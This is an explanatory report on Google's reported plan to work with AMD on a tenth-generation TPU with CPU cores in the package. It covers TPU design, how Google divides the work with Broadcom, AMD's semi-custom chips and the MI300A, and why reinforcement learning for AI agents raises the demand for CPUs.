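# Google's reported plan for an AMD-designed hybrid TPU

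## What a TPU is and who builds it

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is Google's in-house chip for artificial intelligence. Google is working with the processor maker AMD on a tenth-generation TPU that might carry general-purpose processor cores next to the AI hardware, according to *Google reportedly taps AMD to design next-generation TPU*, a Tom's Hardware article of 16 August 2026. The claim comes from a single client note by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which called it "market chatter", and neither Google nor AMD has confirmed it. How plausible it is depends on what a TPU can do and how Google already shares the work of building one.

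### What the chip computes

A TPU is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), meaning a chip for one kind of task. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in any computer, runs whatever program it receives. A TPU does matrix arithmetic. A neural network consists of layers, and in most layers the work comes down to multiplying a list of input numbers $x$ by a large table of learned numbers $W$, the weights, and adding up the products:

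$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

Each term in that sum requires one multiplication and one addition, and a large language model performs billions of these operations for each word it produces. Chips for this arithmetic are called accelerators, and the best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia and AMD sell.

A CPU can do the same arithmetic, but it wastes energy. In the talk *Architectures for the AI Era*, Jouppi (2025), a senior TPU engineer at Google, attributed the waste to control logic and to constantly fetching numbers from memory and registers, which use more energy than the arithmetic. To reduce this waste, Google used a systolic array, a grid of small units that each multiply two numbers, add the product to a running sum and pass the result to a neighbour. The weights stay in the grid while the inputs flow through it, so a number fetched once is used in more than a hundred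 operations.

The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 units running at 700 million cycles a second. Each unit did two operations per cycle, so the chip's peak speed was 65,536 × 2 × 0.7 billion, or about 92 trillion operations a second. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), Google's paper on the chip by Jouppi, Young and colleagues, gives the same peak figure. Control logic took up only 2 per cent of the chip's area.

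### Why it needs a CPU beside it

A chip this simple cannot run ordinary software. Google Cloud's documentation page *TPU architecture* gives word processing and bank transactions as examples of what it cannot do. Every TPU therefore depends on a host CPU, the server CPU that supplies data to the attached accelerators and controls them. The host fetches data from storage, prepares it and streams it into a queue. The TPU loads the data from the queue into its own memory, processes it, and puts the results in a second queue for the host to collect.

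The first TPU depended on its host even more, because the host also sent it every instruction, over the PCIe connection that servers use for expansion cards. Jouppi and colleagues explained in 2017 that tight integration with a CPU might have delayed the chip, so Google made a card that would plug into its existing servers as a GPU does. The card was running in data centres 15 months after the project began. A hybrid TPU, which here means a TPU with CPU cores in the same package, would reverse the decision to keep the two separate.

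Later TPUs fetch their own instructions. Each core has a small scalar unit that handles control flow and calculates memory addresses. This unit is not a CPU in the sense of the August report, because it cannot run an operating system or the ordinary programs that a host runs.

Hosts are still a large part of any TPU system. Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, has four chips per host, so a full installation of 9,216 chips has 2,304 hosts. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) names host failures as the main threat to keeping such a machine available. A host that is too slow can also leave expensive accelerators idle while they wait for data. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives this as a reason for pairing Google's newest TPUs with Axion, the company's own CPU.

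### Eight generations

The first TPU, in service from 2015, handled only inference, which means running models that are already trained. TPU v2 (2017) could also train models, and v3 (2018) and v4 (2021) enlarged the same design. The fifth generation came in two versions, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a cost-optimised v5e and a faster v5p. Trillium, the sixth generation, was designed more for inference, and Ironwood followed in 2025. In April 2026 Google announced the eighth generation as two chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Tom's Hardware called this split a first, though v5e and v5p had been close to one. The range has since grown to four systems, according to Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*.

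The basic design hardly changed through all this. Jouppi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the block diagram of TPU v2 still fits every training TPU up to Ironwood. Google mostly added more and bigger copies of the same parts. Putting CPU cores in the package would be a bigger change than any of those.

### Inside the package

At this size, what people call a chip is usually several pieces of silicon, called dies. The factory prints dies on a round wafer and then cuts them apart. A package is the housing that joins one or more dies and their memory into a single component, which then goes onto a circuit board.

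Ironwood, a typical TPU, has two large compute dies in the middle and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in rows on either side. Each stack is a pile of memory dies, placed so close to the compute dies that data travels only millimetres. Together the stacks hold 192 gigabytes and can deliver about 7.3 terabytes a second. TPU 8i also has a separate input/output die, which ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) shows next to the compute dies.

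Dies made to be combined like this are called chiplets. Designers use them partly because the machines that print chips cannot expose much more than 800 square millimetres at once. Smaller dies also waste less silicon, because a defect spoils only the die it falls on. A chiplet that works can also go into another product, which matters most for a hybrid TPU. A CPU chiplet could in principle sit next to Google's compute dies without a complete redesign of those dies.

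The dies still need wiring between them, far finer than a circuit board can provide, and there are several ways to get it:

- CoWoS, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, sets dies and HBM side by side on a shared layer that carries the wiring.
- SoIC, also from TSMC, stacks dies on top of one another with very dense connections.
- EMIB-T, from Intel, joins neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges set into the base of the package, so that no large silicon layer has to run under everything.

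These methods can be combined. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes a platform from the chip company Broadcom that uses both SoIC and CoWoS and can hold more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon, compared with roughly 2,500 for the conventional side-by-side layout. The first product on it has four compute dies, one input/output die and six HBM modules. AMD also has experience with SoIC, which the SemiAnalysis note listed as one of the company's attractions for Google.

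### Who does which step

Google first designs the architecture, deciding how many matrix units and how much memory the chip should have, which number formats it should handle and how thousands of chips should connect. In the next step, logic design, engineers describe in code what each circuit must do in every clock cycle, then simulate the code to find mistakes while they are still cheap to fix. Google also does most of this work for the computing part of the chip. "Google brings the compute," the analyst Stacy Rasgon said in a CNBC article that Newsio (2024) reposted, while Broadcom does "all the peripheral stuff" around it.

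Physical design turns the code into a layout. Engineers place billions of transistors, route the wires between them, and check that signals arrive on time and that no spot overheats. Google's design partners do much of this work. These firms turn Google's TPU architecture into a manufacturable chip or supply parts of it. Broadcom has been a design partner since the beginning, and the Taiwanese firm MediaTek joined more recently. Jon Peddie Research describes Broadcom's job as translating Google's specifications into silicon that a factory can make.

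The input/output circuits are the partner's speciality. The most important are SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) circuits, which combine a chip's many parallel signals into a few very fast streams, send them down a wire and separate them at the other end. TPU v2 already had 64 of these on its links to other TPUs, each running at 40 gigabits a second, for a total of 2.56 terabits a second per chip. SerDes circuits are partly analogue and hard to get right, so few firms want to develop their own.

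Broadcom supplies its SerDes as an intellectual property (IP) block, a finished, reusable piece of chip design that one firm can license or supply to another. A CPU core can also be an IP block, so AMD could contribute to a TPU without designing all of it. A commenter on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum, said Google originally chose Broadcom, then named Avago, because it had the best SerDes. This is plausible, but it is hearsay. Avago had acquired its custom-chip business only in 2013, through its purchase of LSI (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023, *Broadcom’s Google TPU Revenue Explosion, Networking Boom, VMWare Integration*).

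The design partner also plans the package, working with TSMC to decide how the dies and memory will fit together. The finished design then goes to the factory, a step called tape-out. A mistake found after tape-out can require new printing masks and cause months of delay.

TSMC then makes the wafers and does the advanced packaging, using HBM from memory manufacturers. It also makes custom AI chips for Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and by May 2026 Tom's Hardware judged that TSMC's packaging capacity limited output more than its wafer production did. Google buys the finished TPUs through Broadcom and pays it a substantial margin, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, a SemiAnalysis report. In an April 2026 securities filing, Broadcom described its agreement with Google as one to "develop and supply" future generations of TPUs.

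Sources differ on how Google and Broadcom divide the work. The August article in Tom's Hardware calls Broadcom the "actual silicon designer" of past TPUs, which fits the physical design and the input/output circuits but understates Google's role in the rest. Jouppi listed codesign "from compiler down to chip physical design" among the principles of TPU v2, and credited a reworked physical layout with making room for a second matrix unit in each core of TPU v3. Those slides concern chips from 2017 and 2018 and don't show whose engineers drew the layout, but they suggest that Google did much more than write a specification. So "working with AMD on a TPU" could describe anything from a full design partnership to licensing one CPU core.

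Jouppi and colleagues estimated in 2026 that a TPU takes two to three years to go from design to deployment. On that schedule, a TPU begun in the summer of 2026 would reach data centres in 2028 or 2029.

### Why a custom chip needs volume

Most of the design work costs the same whether TSMC then makes a thousand chips or a million. If $F$ is the fixed cost of the design, $v$ the cost of making one more chip and $N$ the number made, each chip costs

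$$c = \frac{F}{N} + v$$

Suppose, for illustration, that engineers, design software, licences for IP blocks and printing masks cost $500 million in total. That adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip if 50,000 are made, or $250 if 2 million are made. Patel and colleagues valued 400,000 Ironwoods in finished racks at about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip including its share of the rack. The design cost would be about 40 per cent of that figure at the smaller volume and 1 per cent at the larger.

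The alternative is to buy an off-the-shelf accelerator, whose price includes the seller's profit. Suppose, again for illustration, that a custom chip costs $2,500 less. The buyer then recovers the $500 million after 200,000 chips. A buyer who needs only 50,000 chips saves $125 million on them but loses $375 million overall, while one who needs 2 million comes out $4.5 billion ahead.

Google's history follows this arithmetic. It began discussing special chips for its data centres in 2006 but held off, because the few programs that would have benefited could run on spare capacity at almost no cost. That changed in 2013, when Google projected that it would need to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day, according to Jouppi and colleagues (2017). Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* cites production forecasts of about 4 million TPUs for 2026,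 5 million for 2027 and 7 million for 2028. The AI company Anthropic alone has committed to using up to a million.

Even with millions of TPUs made each year, a hybrid TPU that suited only some customers and some kinds of training would have to recover its design cost from its own, smaller volume. Google could lower that cost by reusing its existing compute dies and a CPU core that AMD had already designed and tested for its server processors. The fixed cost might then fall from the assumed $500 million to, for example, $150 million, which would reduce the fixed cost per chip in a run of 50,000 from $10,000 to $3,000.

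## AMD's custom chips, 2013 to mid-2026

In 2013, AMD set up a business it calls semi-custom, which takes CPU cores, graphics units and other IP blocks from AMD's own products and assembles them into a chip for one customer. The first customers made game consoles, and data-centre customers came much later.

### Game consoles and the semi-custom model

Sony's PlayStation 4 and Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, each running on an AMD chip with a CPU and a GPU on one die. Both chips have eight CPU cores of AMD's Jaguar design, and their GPUs belong to the same AMD family. The PlayStation 4 has 18 active GPU compute units and 8 gigabytes of fast graphics memory, which the CPU and GPU share. The Xbox One has 12 active compute units and slower, cheaper main memory, with 32 megabytes of very fast memory on the die to compensate.

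Both companies needed chips that weren't sold off the shelf, but they didn't have to pay for a new CPU core. The customer usually contributes to the engineering cost while AMD develops the chip, then buys finished chips from AMD for as long as it makes the console. AMD lays out the chip and deals with the factory. Broadcom does similar work for Google, but AMD also designs the processors in a console.

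AMD's semi-custom business grew large but for years depended on gaming. In 2020, its contracts had an expected lifetime revenue of about $20 billion, all from gaming, according to chief executive Lisa Su's slides for AMD's November 2025 analyst day (Su, 2025). Sales rise and fall with the console cycle. AMD (2026) reported gaming revenue of $3.9 billion for 2025, up 51 per cent, and attributed the rise partly to higher semi-custom sales. In the second quarter of 2026, gaming revenue fell 31 per cent from a year earlier to $779 million, which AMD (2026) attributed to lower semi-custom sales. AMD therefore had a commercial reason to look for semi-custom customers outside gaming.

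### Xilinx and Pensando

Two purchases in 2022 gave AMD more to offer custom-chip customers. In February it completed its takeover of Xilinx for about $49 billion in AMD shares. Xilinx was the leading maker of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. Makers of network equipment, radar and test instruments use FPGAs where volumes are too small for an ASIC or requirements keep changing. Xilinx also sold chips that combined this programmable logic with Arm CPU cores and small AI processors, and it had its own SerDes circuits. In 2011 it shipped an FPGA with four dies side by side on a silicon layer, one of the first products built with the TSMC packaging method now called CoWoS.

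AMD bought Pensando in May 2022 for about $1.9 billion. Pensando made data processing units, which handle network traffic, storage and security so that the host CPU does not have to. AMD now uses Pensando's technology to connect its AI servers. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, a July 2026 SemiAnalysis report by Shan, Nishball and Xie, described two 800-gigabit Pensando network chips for each GPU in Helios, AMD's first AI system to fill a whole rack. Google would probably have less use for this part of AMD, because TPUs already have their own links to one another.

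The Xilinx purchase also gave AMD a second semi-custom operation, separate from consoles, in its embedded segment. *AMD Embedded Business Transformation* (AMD, 2025) describes mixing and matching IP blocks to make a single chip for each application. Salil Raje (2025), who runs the segment, listed the available blocks at the analyst day: FPGA logic, x86 CPUs, Arm-based systems, GPUs, AI engines, SerDes and radio circuits. His slide also listed "customer chiplet integration" and support for the customer's own IP, the kind of arrangement a hybrid TPU would need.

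### The Instinct MI300A

AMD had already combined CPU and accelerator dies in one package in its own Instinct MI300A, which it launched in December 2023, mainly for supercomputers. The technology site tbreak cited the chip as the precedent in its article on the Google report, and it is the closest one available.

The MI300A has 13 logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Its base is a silicon interposer, the shared wiring layer of a CoWoS package. Four input/output dies sit on the interposer, with the memory stacks along their outer edges. These four dies contain the memory controllers, the external links and 256 megabytes of cache, and the GPU and CPU dies are stacked on top of them. Three of the input/output dies carry two GPU dies each, for a total of 228 compute units. The fourth carries three CPU dies with eight cores each, for a total of 24 cores. These cores use the Zen 4 design, which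 AMD also used in its server processors.

AMD joined the upper and lower dies with hybrid bonding, the technique behind TSMC's SoIC. Copper pads on the two dies fuse directly, without the solder bumps that usually connect stacked parts, so the pads can sit much closer together and signals between the dies need less energy. The memory sits beside the stack and connects through the interposer. AMD calls this combination of stacking and side-by-side placement 3.5D packaging.

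For a sister product, the MI300X, AMD replaced this design's three CPU dies with two more GPU dies and fitted larger memory stacks. The MI300X is an ordinary accelerator that needs a host CPU elsewhere in the server. AMD could therefore offer versions with and without CPU cores from largely the same set of parts.

The HBM holds 128 gigabytes and delivers up to 5.3 terabytes a second, both less than Ironwood's. Unusually, the CPU cores and the GPU share it as one memory. In a conventional server each has its own, so a program prepares its data in the CPU's memory, reserves space in the GPU's memory, copies the data across, runs the calculation and copies the results back. On the MI300A the CPU writes the data once and passes its location to the GPU. The hardware keeps the two processors' caches consistent, so the GPU does not read an old value after the CPU has changed it.

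The time for a transfer is the amount of data divided by the bandwidth. Suppose a program hands over 16 gigabytes through a PCIe 5.0 connection, which carries roughly 64 gigabytes a second in each direction:

$$t_{\text{copy}} = \frac{16}{64} = 0.25 \text{ seconds}, \qquad t_{\text{read}} = \frac{16}{5300} \approx 0.003 \text{ seconds}$$

The copy takes about 80 times as long as reading the same data from the GPU's own memory at full speed. The delay is negligible for a program that copies once and then calculates for an hour, but a program that passes data back and forth every few milliseconds can spend most of its time waiting unless it overlaps the copying with other work.

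*Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs* (Wahlgren, Schieffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the shared memory's latency, its bandwidth and the overhead of keeping the caches consistent. It also compared two versions of six applications, one that manages separate CPU and GPU copies of its data and one that keeps a single copy. The single-copy versions could match or beat the others in speed while using up to 44 per cent less memory, close to the 50 per cent maximum for a program that had held everything twice. The study did not test reinforcement learning, and its results do not show how a TPU would behave with the same arrangement.

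Sharing memory also has drawbacks. The operating system, the CPU's programs and the GPU's data must all fit into the same 128 gigabytes, and the buyer cannot add cheap memory modules later. HBM is also an expensive way to store data that only the CPU needs.

The MI300A is used at scale in El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Each node has four MI300As and no separate host CPU, so the CPU cores inside the package run the operating system. The machine contains more than 44,000 of the chips, which is a lot for a supercomputer but about 1 per cent of the 4 million TPUs that Peddie forecasts for 2026. AMD has shown that a package with CPU and accelerator dies works, but it did not repeat the design in its next generations of AI accelerators. Helios, its main AI product, has one separate CPU for every four GPUs, according to Shan and colleagues.

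### Packaging after the MI300A

AMD did keep the stacking in the MI455X, the GPU in Helios. It has eight compute dies bonded on top of two base dies, each close to the largest size that a chip-printing machine can expose. Next to them are two input/output dies and 12 stacks of the newer HBM4 memory, totalling 432 gigabytes. Shan and colleagues counted 3,470 square millimetres of logic silicon, more than in any other package then shipping. They also believed the MI455X was the first chip with active bridges, small pieces of silicon that refresh a signal as it passes between two dies rather than only carrying it.

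They wrote that AMD was still the only company to have adopted SoIC-X, the version of TSMC's SoIC that uses hybrid bonding. This appears to conflict with Tom's Hardware's May 2026 description of a Broadcom platform that also uses SoIC, unless they meant only accelerators already shipping in volume. Either way, AMD had more experience than most companies, because it had sold processors with bonded dies for several years before the MI455X.

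AMD was weaker in SerDes. Up to 85 per cent of the links across the back of a Helios rack need retimers, chips that receive a fading signal and send out a clean copy. Shan and colleagues put the number at more than 550 per rack and blamed either poor SerDes quality or AMD's decision to make each input/output die handle several protocols. The retimers add cost and power, and AMD buys them from Broadcom. AMD could still supply CPU dies or packaging, but its weaker SerDes make it a less convincing replacement for Broadcom across a whole TPU.

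### AMD's own account of custom silicon

At its analyst day on 11 November 2025, AMD presented its semi-custom business as having grown beyond consoles. Su put the expected lifetime revenue of its contracts at more than $45 billion, up from $20 billion in 2020, and listed aerospace and defence, automotive, data centres and wireless as markets alongside gaming. Raje valued semi-custom wins since 2022 in those four newer markets at about $15 billion. These figures are AMD's own projections, and the company named no data-centre customer in the slides. Raje gave security and programmable FPGA logic as the attractions for data-centre buyers, which sounds more like networking or control chips than AI accelerators.

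Three weeks later an analyst asked Su whether AMD would build an ASIC for a customer. She replied that AMD had a semi-custom business, but "I don't call that an ASIC business", according to AMD's transcript, *UBS's 2025 Global Technology and AI Conference* (2025). She said an ASIC firm makes whatever chip the customer asks for, and that this was not necessarily where AMD did best. She wanted projects that combined AMD's IP with the customer's to produce something neither had alone.

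Her refusal was more about copying Broadcom's business than about working on accelerators. A hybrid TPU with AMD's CPU cores and Google's matrix units would meet her condition fairly well, but a conventional TPU that needed AMD only for layout would not.

Su was polite about the TPU but said it was less programmable and flexible than AMD's GPUs. AMD expected ASICs to take 20 to 25 per cent of a data-centre chip market worth more than $1 trillion in 2030. Because AMD sells GPUs, it had an interest in saying that they would keep the rest. Even so, the ASIC share would be worth at least $200 billion a year, which gave AMD a reason to compete with Broadcom for it.

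Later in December, Matt Ramsay, AMD's head of investor relations, said the market did not have to go "completely GPU or completely custom" (transcript, *Barclays Annual Global Technology Conference*, 2025). He gave the example of the MI430, for which AMD had replaced the main compute chiplet in its MI450 design with one better suited to scientific computing. He said AMD could make the same kind of swap for part of an AI workload without redesigning all the silicon.

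On its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, AMD (2026) said its semi-custom work was expanding with data-centre and communications customers, again without naming any. At a Bank of America conference on 2 June, AMD (2026) described talks with companies about CPUs for accelerators that they and others were about to launch. The companies wanted to know which CPU would keep an expensive accelerator busiest. These talks were about selling host processors, but they could lead to talks about putting the CPU in the same package as the accelerator.

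### Testing the "first real involvement"

The SemiAnalysis note, as tbreak quoted it, described a TPU as AMD's "first real involvement in a custom AI ASIC project". AMD had already made data-centre chips for a single customer, so whether the description is right depends mostly on what counts as an ASIC.

One of them is a CPU, the EPYC 9V64H, which has HBM in the package and which AMD makes only for Microsoft's Azure cloud. In November 2024 Microsoft announced cloud servers that each use four of these chips, with a combined memory bandwidth of nearly 7 terabytes a second. The trade press identified the chip as a member of the MI300 family that has only CPU dies, where the MI300A has both CPU and GPU dies. It is a custom data-centre chip, but it is designed for scientific and engineering simulation and has no AI accelerator.

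A custom GPU for Meta is harder to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's view. On 24 February 2026, AMD (2026) announced that Meta would deploy up to 6 gigawatts of its GPUs over five years, starting with a custom version of the MI450. Su said the two companies had started with Meta's most important workloads and designed the chip around them. She also said it was the first time AMD had made "a custom GPU of this style".

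In the same call, Su said AMD was "not doing full ASIC", which would usually take much longer. Jean Hu, the finance chief, added that the chip needed no additional tape-out and very little extra spending. Su estimated that at least 95 per cent of the software work would carry over to other MI450 customers. A chip that fits this description is a new arrangement of existing AMD dies.

The hardware that Shan and colleagues described fits this account. Meta's version has four compute dies instead of eight and six memory stacks instead of 12, and each stack is eight memory dies high instead of 12. It therefore has half the compute silicon and, if the memory dies are the same size, a third of the memory. The full chip has two base dies, each with four compute dies above it and presumably six memory stacks beside it, so AMD could make Meta's version from one base die and the parts that go with it.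 That would explain why Meta's version needed no new tape-out, although AMD has not said so.

Meta wanted the smaller chip for recommendation systems, the software that chooses posts and advertisements for each user. With the same number of CPUs, halving the GPU also doubles the CPU power available per unit of GPU power. But any special version has a narrower market, which limits its sales volume. Meta's language-model researchers had no interest in the cut-down chip, according to Shan and colleagues, who expected it to reduce AMD's sales to Meta.

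SemiAnalysis had published the details of this GPU three weeks before its August note, so it evidently did not count a rearranged AMD product as a custom AI ASIC. Su had made the same distinction. On that definition, no publicly known AMD chip contradicts the phrase. It would be wrong if "custom AI chip" simply meant an AI chip made for one buyer. There is also some doubt because one of the unnamed data-centre wins in Raje's slides could in principle be an accelerator.

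By mid-2026 AMD had not shown that it could take another firm's accelerator design and deliver it at volume. AMD's engineers knew every die in the Meta GPU and had tested the connections between them for their own products. A TPU would be different because they would have to work from Google's logic, or fit their own dies to an interface Google had specified. They would also depend on Google to find faults in its part, and a late change on either side could force the other to redo finished work.

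Even the Meta GPU was unproven. AMD was still supplying samples of the MI450 series in June. On the second-quarter call of 4 August, Su said that Helios was in production and would first ship later in the quarter, according to Statementdog's transcript, *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Shan and colleagues had reported that production had started slowly, with problems in the cabling and the rack's backplane. Broadcom, by comparison, had been delivering TPUs to Google for about a decade.

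## How reinforcement learning raised the need for CPUs, 2021 to mid-2026

According to the August reports, the reason for putting CPU cores into a TPU is reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model acts, a program or another model scores the result, and the training software uses the scores to change the model. Much of the acting and scoring happens in ordinary software, which an accelerator cannot run.

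Pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, needs much less CPU work than RL. The data exists before the run starts. *CPUs are Back*, a SemiAnalysis report (Wong and Patel, 2026), describes how CPUs store, divide and index it. The hosts then stream it to the accelerators. Each batch takes about the same amount of work, so a host can prepare the next one while the accelerators process the current one. In RL, the model produces its own training data. If the task is to fix a bug, a CPU has to run whatever code the model writes, and nobody knows in advance how long that will take.

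### One training step

A rollout is one attempt by the model at a task, from the first token (a word or part of a word) to the score. The environment is the program the model acts in, such as a browser, a simulator or a code sandbox, which is a sealed-off copy of a computer system. For a model that fixes software, a training step goes like this:

1. **Start-up.** CPU servers start a sandbox for each rollout and load the right code and tools into it. The accelerators cannot begin that rollout yet.
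2. **Generation.** The accelerators read the task and produce tokens until the model asks for a tool, for example to run a test. The sandbox keeps its files and memory, but its CPU cores have almost nothing to do.
3. **Tool call.** A CPU runs the command and returns the output. The rollout's place on the accelerator is now idle unless another rollout fills it. Generation and tool calls alternate, typically 30 to 50 times for a task from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs.
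4. **Scoring.** CPUs run tests on the finished code. Where no such test exists, another model may judge the answer, which takes accelerators again.
5. **Update.** The training accelerators calculate how to change the weights. The sandboxes have no work, and in a simple system the generating accelerators wait too.
6. **Weight copy.** The training accelerators send the new weights to the generating ones, which cannot start the next step without them.

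For the update, many systems use a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts each task several times. The software compares each rollout's score $r_i$ with the scores of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts pass the tests and score 1, while the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a normalized score of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failures less likely. The group can't be used for training until its slowest rollout has finished, so one slow test can hold up the other seven rollouts.

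Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollArt*, timed this cycle at the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on SWE-bench tasks, using 32 Nvidia GPUs and 128 rollouts per step. An average step took 366 seconds, of which generation took 54 per cent, the update 23 per cent and sandbox start-up 15 per cent. The remaining 8 per cent presumably included the tool calls. Steps in which sandboxes failed to start in time averaged 513 seconds, and start-up took 78 per cent of their rollout phase. The delays came mainly from crowded networks and overloaded servers as hundreds of sandboxes loaded their software at once, and CPU cores inside the accelerator's package would not relieve the network congestion.

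Copying the weights can also be slow. Gao and colleagues measured 30 seconds over Ethernet and 9 seconds over a faster InfiniBand network for a 32-billion-parameter model, whose weights total about 61 gigabytes.

### Where TPU systems put the environment

Google had to decide where to run environments well before language models used tools. *Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, Kroiss and colleagues, 2021) described two systems from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The models were small and the environments were mostly games. Each host controlled four dual-core TPU chips.

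In the first system, Anakin, the environment runs on the TPU. A programmer writes the environment in JAX, a library for numerical computing, and a compiler combines it with the model and the update into one TPU program. No data has to go back to the host during the run. With small networks and simple grid worlds, an eight-core TPU ran 5 million environment steps a second. But the environment must consist of array arithmetic that a TPU can do, which rules out a sandbox with a compiler and a test suite.

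The second system, Sebulba, runs ordinary programs such as Atari games on the host CPU. Some of the eight TPU cores compute the agent's actions and the others train the agent on the results, often in a ratio of one to three. Several CPU threads share each acting core, which stays busy by working on one thread's games while another thread advances its own. On one eight-core TPU, Sebulba could train an agent on 200 million Atari frames in about an hour, for roughly $2.88.

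The Sebulba hosts in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2020) had 56 CPU cores for eight TPU cores, or 14 CPU cores per TPU chip. *CoBERL* (2021) filled its hosts' memory with data about the state of its agents, so it moved the environments to 64 remote servers and ran 1,024 episodes at once. By 2021, TPU users had run environments on the TPU, on its host and on separate servers. A hybrid TPU would add a fourth place, its own CPU cores, but it would not help with a shortage of memory unless those cores had plenty of memory.

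### What the measurements show

How much an AI agent needs the CPU depends heavily on the tools it uses. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) timed five agents on two machines, one with a 64-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, the other with a 72-core Nvidia Grace CPU and a faster H200 GPU. An agent that searched a 115-gigabyte document collection spent up to 89 per cent of its time on the search, which ran on the CPU. An agent that solved maths problems with an online calculator spent 77 to 88 per cent of its time running the language model. For a coding agent, running code took 25 or 38 per cent of the time on the first machine, depending on the benchmark, and up to 65 per cent on the second.

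Raj and colleagues concluded that a faster GPU can shift the bottleneck to the CPU. This must be true to some extent, because shortening one part of a job increases the rest's share of the total time. But their two machines also had different CPUs, and the coding tools slowed down more on the Grace CPU under heavy load, so the GPU may not explain the whole difference. The study also covered agents in use, not in training, with models of at most 32 billion parameters. A larger model usually generates more slowly, which would reduce the tools' share of the time. Some of the researchers work for Intel, which sells CPUs.

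They also found a limit to how much work the CPUs could handle. With 128 tasks running at once, three of the five agents had more processes than the machine had cores, and going from 64 tasks to 128 brought little or no extra output. One agent's text-summarising step took about twice as long.

Tools can run for a long time without using much CPU capacity, however. *AgentCgroup* (2026) examined 144 coding tasks and found that tool calls and start-up took 55 to 60 per cent of the total time, but that memory limited the number of agents per machine before CPU capacity did. A tool call may wait for a disk or a download, or use only one of the four cores reserved for it.

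Measurements from RL training show the same gap. *ARL-Tangram* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied training at the Chinese company Xiaomi and found that coding environments were in use for 47 per cent of their lifetime. When the researchers halved the outside resources available to a job, tool calls and training steps took longer. A shortage of CPUs can therefore slow a job even though each environment is idle for about half its lifetime.

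The figures that DeepSeek and Amazon published in autumn 2026 are lower still, because they count the CPU work itself. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reported that about 90 per cent of sandboxes used no more than 5 per cent of their requested CPU capacity on average. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found average CPU use of 10.5 per cent in a sample of 198 sandboxes at Amazon. Amazon's sandboxes spent 74 to 91 per cent of their lifetimes waiting for the model's next action.

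A second kind of CPU work takes place on the host, which has to turn text into tokens and tell each GPU what to run next. When one GPU gets its instructions late, the others wait for it. Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, ran models on four or eight GPUs and compared barely more than one host core per GPU with up to eight. With enough cores, the first token arrived 1.47 to 7.11 times sooner, and some of the configurations with too few cores timed out.

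There is a stronger case for putting cores close to the accelerator for this work than for a sandbox, because delays of milliseconds matter. But eight cores per GPU is modest, and Chung and colleagues recommended simply buying more cores. They also tested only Nvidia GPUs. TPUs fetch their own instructions, so a slow host might delay them less, although it would still have to convert the text.

### How many cores an accelerator needs

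A rough estimate of the cores needed for tool calls takes three inputs:

$$C = R \times f \times c$$

Here $R$ is the number of rollouts in progress per accelerator, $f$ the share of its time that a rollout spends in tools, and $c$ the average number of cores a tool call keeps busy. With 256 rollouts, 20 per cent and one core, the answer is about 51 cores. The result is proportional to each input:

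| Case | Rollouts | Share of time in tools | Cores per call | Cores needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 256 | 20% | 1 | 51 |
| Half as many rollouts | 128 | 20% | 1 | 26 |
| Quick tools | 256 | 5% | 1 | 13 |
| Slow tools | 256 | 50% | 1 | 128 |
| Builds that use four cores | 256 | 20% | 4 | 205 |
| Calls that mostly wait for a network | 256 | 20% | 0.1 | 5 |
| Generation twice as fast | 256 | 33% | 1 | 85 |

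The last row shows the effect of a faster accelerator. Suppose a rollout spends 80 seconds generating and 20 seconds in tools. If a new chip halves the generation time, the rollout takes 60 seconds, and tools take a third of that. The accelerator now finishes more rollouts per hour and needs 85 CPU cores to run their tools.

These are averages. If the rollouts call their tools independently of one another, the number of cores in use varies around 51 with a standard deviation of

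$$\sqrt{256 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 6.4$$

so 64 cores would be enough about 98 per cent of the time. Rollouts that start together are not independent, though. In one set of Amazon's training runs, requests for new sandboxes averaged 1.8 a second but once reached 132 in a single second.

The formula also assumes that rollouts share cores. If each sandbox reserves a core for as long as it exists, 256 rollouts need 256 cores, regardless of the share of time they spend running tools.

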